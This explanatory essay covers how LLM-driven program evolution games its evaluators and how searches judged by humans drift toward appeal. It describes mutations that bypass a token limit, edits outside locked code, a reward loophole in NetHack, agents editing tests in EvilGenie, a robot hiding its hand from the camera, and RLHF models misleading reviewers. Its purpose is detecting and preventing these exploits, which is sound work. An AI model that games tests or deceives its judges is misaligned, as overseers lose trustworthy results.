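An exploit can start as an ordinary coding mistake. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that save memory in language models. A model reading a long text stores data about every token in a "KV cache", and the programs decide which tokens to drop. In the final test, they had to drop 88% of the tokens and still let the model answer questions about the text correctly.

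Two of the evolved programs scored 95.6, and a model that dropped no tokens scored 95.7. The gap was suspiciously small, so the researchers counted the tokens each program kept and found that both had kept all of them.

The original code sorted the tokens from least to most important and returned only the last k, the number permitted. A mutation deleted the five characters that selected the last k, so the program returned the whole list, and the evaluator did not check its length.

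The mistake also hid how good the programs were at the real task. If a program keeps every token, its ranking of them doesn't affect its score, so selection can no longer improve the ranking. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. Their best policy, from a separate search, scored 84.6.

The repaired evaluator checks the number of tokens at every stage and treats a wrong number as invalid output, so the program gets no credit for its answers. This check is exact and takes little compute, and persuasive text in a program's output can't change its result. But it enforces only the token-count requirement that someone wrote into it.

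Even this requirement may have a gap. Some policies keep or drop tokens in blocks of 20, so the evaluator can't require an exact number from them. As the paper describes the rule for these policies, the program's own block selector determines how many tokens it keeps, so a selector that returned every block would seem to pass. Capping the tokens kept at the permitted number plus one block would prevent that.

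Tests on fresh questions would not have caught the exploit, because keeping the whole text also helps a model answer questions that the search has never used. In a later run, a program with the same fault scored 96.1 on the first set of questions and 95.6 on a larger held-out set.

### Requirements that nobody thinks to write down

Requirements such as "schedule all the transactions" and "keep only k tokens" are easy to check once someone has thought of them, but others seem too obvious to mention. *AI Finds A Way* describes an experiment in evolving an electronic circuit to produce a steady 25 kHz signal. The researchers had removed the capacitors that normally set the frequency, to force an unusual design. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The scoring function sampled the output for two milliseconds and did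 not test where the signal came from.

A reinforcement learning agent playing the dungeon game *NetHack* had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The reward function checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. The agent stayed on the first level, ate a monster that causes hallucinations, and waited until another monster happened to look like the Oracle. It met the reward function's condition in 40% of games.

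Earlier algorithms had used the same *NetHack* environment without finding this loophole. An evaluator that has worked well for years may therefore fail when used with a better model. It seems wise to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, including when a cloud service changes its default model.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Some programs change the evaluation itself. For example, one in the AlphaEvolve study redefined the "length" of a list. The obvious remedy is to separate the code that evolution is allowed to change from the code that measures it.

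Comments that mark code as locked don't prevent a search from changing it. In a longer run of their search, Poudel and colleagues had put the function that selects the tokens outside the editable section. After 1,073 steps, the best program was genuine and scored 90.7. By step 1,264, it had been replaced by a program that scored 95.6 because a mutation had removed the final cut from the locked function. OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't tell the model about the markers, and the software didn't reject edits outside them. The search discarded the genuine program, and the researchers had to go back to it for their result.

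ShinkaEvolve's check for edits outside the markers would have stopped this version of the exploit but not the earlier one, because the faulty function was then in the editable section.

A stricter method is to let the LLM edit any part of the program and then overwrite the important parts just before the test. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) did this in a search for faster ways to train a small language model. The evaluator supplies its own training data, test data and formula for measuring the small model's errors. It also protects the masks that prevent the small model from looking ahead at the words it has to predict. Editing any of these doesn't affect the score.

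The search still found a program that trained the model in 172.7 seconds, compared with a record of 175.2. But no program could improve the error formula, even though a better one might have sped up training. Jin and colleagues accept this as a necessary limitation. They don't report how many exploits the method blocked, so we can't tell how much protection it added.

Protecting the measurements also doesn't help if the score combines them badly. The search ranked programs by

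s = t × ℓ

where t is the time per training step, ℓ is the final error, and lower is better. The task required an error of about 3.28. A program that halved the time per step but raised the error by half, to 4.92, would fail that requirement and still get a score 25% better than before. The researchers left such programs out of their results, but the formula could still favour them as parents. A fixed penalty for missing the error target would be safer, in line with Google Cloud's advice to give every incorrect program a plain failure score.

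### A second agent that looks for exploits

When nobody can list every requirement, a model can read each program and judge whether it does the intended task. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that includes this check. Vesper uses coding agents, which can run and debug a program before submitting it. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent inspects the code. If that agent flags a possible exploit, Vesper removes the program from the pool of possible parents.

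Vesper was tested on the same 26-circle problem as AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, where the score is the sum of the radii. Two models wrote the programs, and the cheaper one always did the inspecting. In half of the tests, the agents could also look up records of earlier attempts. The flag rates are averages of two runs, and the scores are the best of two.

| Model writing the programs | Access to records | Programs flagged | Best score with inspector | Best valid score without |
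|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the inspector, some of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs scored over ten billion. The researchers excluded all scores above 3, and the best remaining program was at least as good as the best one with the inspector in all four rows. Ishibashi and colleagues say that the inspector improved the results for the stronger model, but the best scores don't show this. The inspector also used tokens, so with GPT-5.2-Codex and no records, the search produced 338 programs with the inspector and 452 without it.

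The cutoff works because the circles can't overlap, so their total area is at most 1. The sum of the radii is therefore largest when all 26 circles are the same size, and can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any score above 3 must be false. But a false score of 2.7 would pass, so the evaluator should also check for overlaps and for circles outside the square. In the runs that Oved and colleagues audited, the evaluator checked the program's output, and no winning program cheated on the circle problem. Vesper's agents also worked in a folder that contained the evaluation code, which may explain part of the difference.

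This test was probably easy for a search without an inspector. In one setup, GPT-5.2-Codex matched AlphaEvolve's result after using about a tenth of the token budget, so exploits had little time to disrupt the search. A longer search might benefit more from an inspector.

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. Their evidence comes from two models on one task, and nobody checked whether the flagged programs were really exploits or whether the inspector had missed others. The cheaper model's runs without an inspector contained no impossible scores, which suggests that it did produce few exploits. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, found the opposite trend in Anthropic's reasoning models, which exploited tests less often as they became more capable.

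### How reliable are the checkers?

*EvilGenie* also measured how often automatic checks go wrong. The researchers gave coding agents 154 programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. They ran several checks for exploits, and people reviewed the programs that the checks flagged. The study used no evolutionary search, so the programs had not been selected for getting past a checker.

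GPT-5 judged programs that Codex and Claude Code wrote for problems with clear tests. It caught all four known exploits and wrongly flagged one legitimate program. But a judge that missed half of all exploits would still catch all four about one time in 16. People also couldn't review every unflagged program, so there may have been exploits that nobody found. On nine problems with ambiguous or faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two exploits and wrongly flagged two programs.

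Hidden tests were less reliable. On the clear problems, nine programs passed all the tests the agent could see but failed at least one hidden test. Four of these were honest attempts, most of which had probably missed an unusual case or run too slowly. Three other programs passed every test, including the hidden ones, by using shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general.

Watching for changes to the test files produced false alarms too. Gemini deleted the testing script six times, apparently to tidy up, and its solution was correct each time. In a search, restoring the files and rerunning the test would be better than rejecting such a program.

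These error rates have different consequences in an evolutionary search, because whatever the checker misses can reproduce. Suppose an exploit would leave r times as many offspring as an honest program, and the checker catches a share d of exploits and wrongly rejects a share f of honest programs. Each round, the odds of drawing an exploit are multiplied by

r · (1 − d) / (1 − f)

With r = 2, d = 0.9 and f = 0.02, exploits are multiplied by about 0.2, so they die out quickly. Even a checker that catches slightly more than half of them is good enough.

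But this assumes that the checker has an independent chance of catching each copy. Suppose instead that there are ten kinds of exploit, and the checker always catches nine of them and never the tenth. If the kind it misses starts as one candidate in 1,000, it becomes the majority after ten rounds. Without a checker, the ten kinds together would have become the majority after seven. A model that reads code is probably closer to this second case, because descendants share much of their parent's code, along with the comments that may have misled the model. Switching to a different model every few rounds might help if the models miss different exploits.

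### Checking the winners again

Thorough checks can be slow, but a search doesn't need to run them on every program. An exploit causes most of its harm when the program using it becomes the best in its run, so Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only if it would have become the new best. This took about six checks per run instead of 200.

The second check has to measure something that the first one relied on but did not verify. In the cloud task, a program plans how to send data cheaply between data centres. The simulator calculated the price from the network details that the program itself submitted, and a few programs submitted false ones. Their plans delivered all the data, so the programs passed the coverage check, and rerunning them produced the same false price. Oved and colleagues found the fault only when they compared the submitted network with the real one. Removing one such program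 cut EvoX's advantage on the task from 8% to 5%.

A person could easily look at all six new leaders in a run of 200 programs. For the walking figures, this would probably be enough to notice that the leader was falling over. Looking would help less with the cloud task, where a false plan may look much like a real one, so the person would also need the results of the independent check.

Seven of the winning programs in the cloud task would no longer run, so nobody could audit them afterwards. Oved and colleagues recommend recording during the search how much of the task each program completed. This would have exposed the three-transaction schedules immediately, and a panel could see "3 of 300 completed" next to the score before voting.

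## Do programs drift toward looking good to the human judge?

Programs can drift toward looking good to the human judge whenever the judge sees only part of what they do, usually through a short video, a screen or a summary. Any change that makes a program look better in this view improves its chance of surviving, whether or not the program itself gets better. It is uncertain how strong the drift is, because most of the evidence comes from training models rather than from evolving programs.

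Suppose a walking figure drags its left leg, and the camera always films it from the right. One variant fixes the leg, and another turns the figure slightly so that the right leg hides the left. Both walks look good to the judges, so they have no reason to prefer the one with the repaired leg. If turning the figure takes a smaller code change than fixing the leg, the search will probably produce the turn more often.

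Selection is enough to explain why the turned figure survives, without assuming any intent to deceive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies that describe misaligned models in human terms need stronger evidence before critical safety decisions can rest on them.

A person can see what is wrong with a schedule that contains only 3 of 300 transactions. The turned figure is harder to catch because the person judging it can't see the fault. Whether the fault matters depends on what the program is for. Turning the figure is a good solution in an animated film, where a leg that nobody sees does no harm, but not in a design for a real robot.

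### Quality and appeal

A small model shows when this drift merely slows a search down and when it makes the programs worse. Let Q be a program's true quality and A its appeal, meaning whatever impresses the judge without making the program better. The judged score is

S = Q + bA

where b is the weight the judge gives to appeal. Suppose Q and A both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. Then

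Cov(Q, S) = 1 + bρ

Var(S) = 1 + b² + 2bρ

On average, the best of 16 candidates scores 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. For bell curves, expected quality rises in proportion to the score, at a rate of Cov(Q, S) / Var(S). Multiplying the two gives the expected quality of the winner:

ΔQ = 1.77 · (1 + bρ) / √(1 + b² + 2bρ)

If b = 1 and quality and appeal are independent, this is 1.77 / √2, or 1.25. With an unbiased judge, it would be 1.77. If b = 2 and ρ = −0.6, it is 1.77 × (−0.2) / 1.61, or −0.22, so the winner is slightly worse than the average candidate. The table adds two more cases. All changes are in standard deviations of quality or appeal. The last column is the change in Q plus b times the change in A.

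| Weight on appeal (b) | Correlation (ρ) | Change in quality | Change in appeal | Change in judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.77 | 0 | +1.77 |
| 1 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 | +2.50 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.79 | +1.58 | +3.95 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1.33 | +1.67 | +4.67 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.22 | +1.53 | +2.85 |

In the last row, the judge sees a large improvement while quality falls. If each round's variants scatter around their parent in the same way, ten rounds would lower quality by about 2.2 standard deviations, even though the judged score would rise in every round.

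Quality falls only if bρ is less than −1. This requires that the judge care more about appeal than about quality, and that the two conflict. An easily impressed judge does limited harm if appealing programs also tend to be good ones, as in the fourth row.

More votes don't help with this. Random voting error adds to the variance of S but leaves its covariance with Q unchanged, so it can't turn a gain in quality into a loss. In the last row, quality would fall by 0.15 instead of 0.22 if random error doubled the variance of the score. A larger panel that removed the error would bring back the faster decline.

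Selection can create a correlation of −0.6 between quality and appeal. Suppose the two start out independent, the judge gives appeal a weight of b = 1, and the search keeps the top quarter of programs by judged score. A low-quality program needs high appeal to get into that group, so the correlation among the survivors is about −0.6. Further selection among them still improves quality if b stays at 1, but lowers it if b rises to 2. The weight could rise once all the figures walk properly and the judges have little besides style to compare.

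### Selection and mutation in the Price equation

The same calculation is a special case of the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is a candidate's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. The first term comes from selection and the second from changes between parent and offspring, which here are the language model's mutations.

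Suppose four figures have qualities of 7, 5, 4 and 4. The judges' votes give them 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring, because the last one looks best on video. The parents' average quality is 5. Weighted by offspring, the average is (0 + 5 + 4 + 8) / 4 = 4.25, so the selection part is −0.75. If the language model improves each program by 0.5 when rewriting it, the next generation averages 4.75.

When only the best of 16 programs has offspring, w is 16 for the winner and 0 for the others. The selection part then equals the winner's quality minus the average quality, which is the ΔQ of the model above.

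A rising quality curve doesn't show that human selection is helping. Under the equation, quality can rise in every generation even if the votes are lowering it, as long as the language model's edits raise it faster. With b = 2 and ρ = −0.6, an average improvement of more than 0.22 per rewrite would be enough.

A judge's comments can cause drift through mutation. If a judge writes "looks jerky", the model may smooth the visible movement without fixing what causes the jerks. This would make programs more appealing even if the search chose parents at random.

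### Curves that rise and then fall

In the model above, quality either rises or falls steadily as the judged score increases, but experiments with reward models have found that it rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges because real votes would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used them to choose among a language model's answers, and checked how the large model scored the chosen answers.

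When the small model picks the best of n answers, the large model's score follows

R(d) = d · (α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where α and β depend on the small model and its training data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. If the peak came at n = 16, choosing the best of about 4,200 answers would be no better than taking one at random. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

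They point out that independent noise can't explain the fall. If the small model's score were the true score plus noise of the kind in the second row of the table, the true score would keep rising, only more slowly than the small model's. So either the errors don't follow a bell curve or appeal and quality conflict among the highest scorers. Walking figures could show such a conflict once none of them fall over and looking steadier no longer means walking better.

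This evidence is indirect because the outputs were text answers rather than programs, and the large model's preferences counted as the truth. The experiment shows a stand-in drifting away from its judge, but it did not test whether the judge's own preferences drift away from quality. The same drift could happen when people are the imperfect measure of quality, but that is an inference.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than guessing, so a panel with 800 judgements would have had too few. Those were GPT-3 models, and newer ones may well need fewer comparisons.

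Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the number of comparisons to the formula. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the language model would normally produce. (For the best of n, K is the d² in the formula above.) They prove upper and lower bounds of this form and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

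Going from 800 comparisons to 8,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 16%. Selecting harder without more comparisons eventually brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. For 800 comparisons, the bounds put the limit very roughly between picking one program from 100 and one from a few thousand, even if every comparison is relevant to the choice. This is a reason for caution when a stand-in ranks tens of thousands of programs based on one panel's votes.

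But Aouad and colleagues assume that the comparisons reflect true quality apart from random error. Their limit applies to judges who vote too little. If the judges shared a bias toward what looks good, problems would arise sooner.

### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case with real people. A simulated robot trained on people's choices between short clips was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

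The two looked alike from a single camera angle. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The votes here trained a reward model rather than choosing between programs. Still, the people who cast those votes were the ones misled, and they were watching the same kind of clip that judges see in REvolve and ICPL.

In the same work, human feedback also produced a better backflip than a reward function that the team spent two hours writing. OpenAI calls the backflip from the hand-written function a lot less elegant. Elegance was part of what the team wanted, so it helped here that the judges responded to appearance.

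*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) treats the general case of a judge who sees only part of the behaviour. It proves that if training on such judgements leads to behaviour other than what is really best, at least one of two failures has occurred. In "deceptive inflation", the judge overrates the behaviour more than before, as with the figure that hides its bad leg. In "overjustification", the behaviour gives up some real performance to make its good side visible, as if a figure lifted its feet absurdly high to show that neither leg drags. Both definitions depend only on what the judge believes and how good the behaviour is, not on what the agent was trying to do.

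The risk of overjustification is easy to overlook because showing the judge more usually seems helpful. For example, if a panel complains that it can't see the figures' feet properly, the programs may evolve to make the figures step high, which wastes energy.

### Wrong programs that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's wrong programs harder for people to spot. They asked ten students with Python experience to judge a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition-style problems, some written before the training and some after. The students had ten minutes per program, could run it and write their own tests, and were paid more for correct decisions.

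| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements overall | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that judges approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Time spent per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while the share of correct programs barely changed. Nine of the ten students who judged the programs made more mistakes after the training than before, so the result isn't due to one easily fooled judge.

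The programming model wasn't trained on human votes, although people often cite this result as an effect of training on human approval. There were too few votes, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. The reward agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between students).

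The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test that the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the problem's official tests. If the students' tests had been as hard as the official ones, it would have had about a 2% chance of passing three in a row. The students' tests were evidently much easier, and the training had favoured programs that pass easy tests. A wrong program from before the training passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its judge wrote.

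When Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass all the official tests instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the gap between the reward and real correctness rather than from training itself.

### How well does that result hold up?

Wen and colleagues also found the effect in questions about long stories, but that evidence now looks weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that the answers to 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be found in them. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the argument was true.

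Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments, but not the human study, with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they brought back the shortened stories and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern still didn't return. So the missing text explains much of the difference, but not all of it.

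The critique by Chandna and colleagues casts less doubt on the programming result. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. In a reply printed with the critique, the original team says the setup is realistic because many developers also shorten inputs and people with little time can't check long documents.

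The argument about realism matters less for program search than for claims about commercial chatbots, because a judge who sees 30 seconds of video does lack most of the relevant information, much as the story reward model did. The critique therefore suggests that drift is most likely where neither the judge nor the language model has enough information to tell good work from bad.

Length and style could also sway judges. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed but verbose answers to software questions. Chi and colleagues' website builder wrote longer code when its reward model read code, which they describe as a known problem with such reward models. They also note that people may prefer the look of an application that doesn't work.

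But the first finding is about written answers and the second about a learned reward model, so neither measures how much length sways people who vote on running programs. The effect probably depends on what the judges see. In REvolve and ICPL they saw only videos, so they couldn't see extra code. When judges do see code, researchers could isolate the effect by asking them to choose between two programs that behave identically but differ in length.

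### Why REvolve's results can't settle the matter

A direct test of drift would record how much people like the programs that human votes select in each generation, and how well those programs score on an independent measure. If people liked the selected programs more over the generations while the independent scores stalled or fell, the search would be drifting.

Hazra and colleagues recorded something close to the second. Their plot shows the hand-written fitness score of each generation's best policy rising until about the fifth of seven generations, but it does not include human ratings.

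The plot is also ambiguous about which policy it shows. If "best" means the policy with the highest hand-written score, the curve is little evidence about the policies the judges preferred. And by the Price equation, GPT-4's edits could have raised the score even if the votes had no effect. A second search that chose parents at random would separate the effect of the votes from that of the edits, but REvolve's comparisons don't include one.

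The hand-written score isn't a very demanding measure of driving either. In the new environment with heavy traffic, policies trained on REvolve's best reward function scored 0.68, compared with 0.75 for a human driver, but their drives lasted an average of 135 steps out of a possible 1,000, while the human completed all 1,000. Drives ended early after a collision or for speeding, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. No one voted in that environment, so this isn't evidence that the votes caused any drift, but it does show that a policy can score well without reliably finishing its drives.

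REvolve's fresh judges don't settle whether programs drift toward looking good, because they saw the same kind of clip through the same interface as the original judges. In the model with b = 1 and independent appeal, the winner gains 2.50 points in the first panel's scores, half of it from appeal. New judges equally swayed by appeal would also give it a 2.50-point gain.

The ICPL trial with the running humanoid provides a little evidence against drift. A volunteer picked the runners by eye, and the chosen ones became faster overall. Speed was measured independently of the volunteer's judgement, so this result shows no overall drift. But speed is easy to see in a video, and this was one person in one search. Drift is more likely for qualities that a video doesn't show, such as how much energy a gait uses or how often it fails on rough ground.

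### Giving the judges more to go on

Reading the code can reveal faults that don't show in a video, such as the errors in REvolve's and ICPL's winning reward functions. But selecting programs by their videos does nothing to keep the code readable. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programs became harder to read with training, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The students therefore relied more on their tests, which were misleading.

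A search could prefer shorter programs, as FunSearch does, or reject code that scores too high on some measure of complexity. But a strict length limit might make programs harder to read, if Chandna and colleagues are right that it encourages dense code. Reading code is also slow, so it seems realistic for a few finalists but much less so for 16 programs in every generation.

Letting judges run the programs exposes some faults, since a person who can turn the camera will notice the hidden leg. But the students in the programming study could run everything and were still misled, because they kept trying the same easy inputs. The remedy is to supply difficult inputs that the search has never used, such as very large numbers for a sorting program or a slope for a walking figure. If the same inputs are reused every generation, the search will adapt to them too.

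Changing the view between clips works in a similar way. Suppose b = 2 and a program's appeal from one angle is independent of both its quality and its appeal from other angles. With one angle, selecting the top-scoring program of 16 gains 0.79 standard deviations of quality. If judges score the average of four angles, the variance due to appeal falls to a quarter and the gain rises to 1.25. Showing each judge a different random angle would achieve much the same without longer clips. Neither method reduces the effect of appeal that is visible from every angle, such as a confident posture.

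OpenAI's white lines removed one trick after the researchers had noticed it, whereas random views don't require anyone to know the trick in advance.

### Do critiques help, or mislead as well?

A language model could look for faults and show the judges a short critique before they vote. Wen and colleagues list critiques, model-written tests and debates between models as possible aids. But they say that, apart from one 2022 study of critiques, most of this research has not tested the aids on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here.

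It is easier to estimate how many faults a critic misses than how it affects people. The strongest model Chi and colleagues tested recognised 71.1% of broken features and 92.1% of working ones. If 20% of the leading programs had a broken feature and a critic were equally accurate on them, 31% of the programs it flagged would be fine, and 7% of those it passed would still be broken. That 7% would be a clear improvement on 20%, at least until the faults the critic misses spread through the population.

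Critiques could also mislead, because the person reading one may have no way to check its argument. In the story experiment, training produced invented quotations and statistics that made wrong answers more convincing. Chandna and colleagues cast doubt on the size of that effect, but they also show when to expect it, since the reward model in that experiment judged arguments without seeing the text they were about. A critic that learns from which critiques people find convincing would be in the same position.

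One way to reduce the risk is to require the critic to give evidence that the judge can check quickly. For example, instead of the opinion "the left leg drags", the critic could say "the left foot stays on the ground from second 4 to second 9", so the judge knows which part of the clip to check. The critic should also not learn from the votes in the same search. Even then, it can choose which true faults to mention, and if it points out a small fault in one program but misses a large fault in another, the judge may vote for the one with the large fault.

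### Fresh judges, variety and stopping early

New judges at the end of a search can detect whether the programs suit only the first panel's tastes. To detect a weakness in judgement that they share with the first panel, they need a better view than it had. They would learn more from a ten-minute drive than from another 30-second clip. In the model with b = 1, judges who could see true quality would score the winner 1.25, and the difference from the first panel's 2.50 would be the part of the gain that came from appeal. Such judgements are slow, but the search needs only a few of them. The new judges would still miss a fault that stays hidden from everyone.

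Keeping a varied population preserves programs that look plainer and may work better, but it doesn't make judges pick them. If every island's judges watch the same kind of clip, all the islands can drift in the same direction.

Variety helps much more if a computer can measure the source of the appeal. An archive could sort programs by code length, or by how much of the figure the camera can see, so that each program competes only with others that have about the same advantage. In the worst case in the table, with b = 2 and ρ = −0.6, choosing the best of 16 programs with equal appeal would raise quality by 1.41 standard deviations instead of lowering it by 0.22. But all 16 would have to be in the same cell, which is a lot for a small search. Someone also has to suspect what is swaying the judges before a computer can measure it.

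Aouad and colleagues also mention research on pessimistic scoring and on combining several reward models, which can both reduce over-optimisation. The equivalent for a panel would be to rank each program by the lowest rating that any group of judges gives it. This works when a trick fools some groups but not others.

Stopping early limits any drift. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping training sooner, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Stopping early helps most if quality rises before it falls. If appeal and quality conflict from the beginning, even the first round lowers quality, and if they are independent, stopping early only gives up real improvements.

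It is also hard to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the large model's scores, but a panel sees only its own ratings, which keep rising after quality peaks. It is easier to let the search run and save each round's winner. After 20 rounds, the 20 saved programs are few enough for careful judges to test at length, and if quality began to fall in round 12, they can go back to the winner of round 11.
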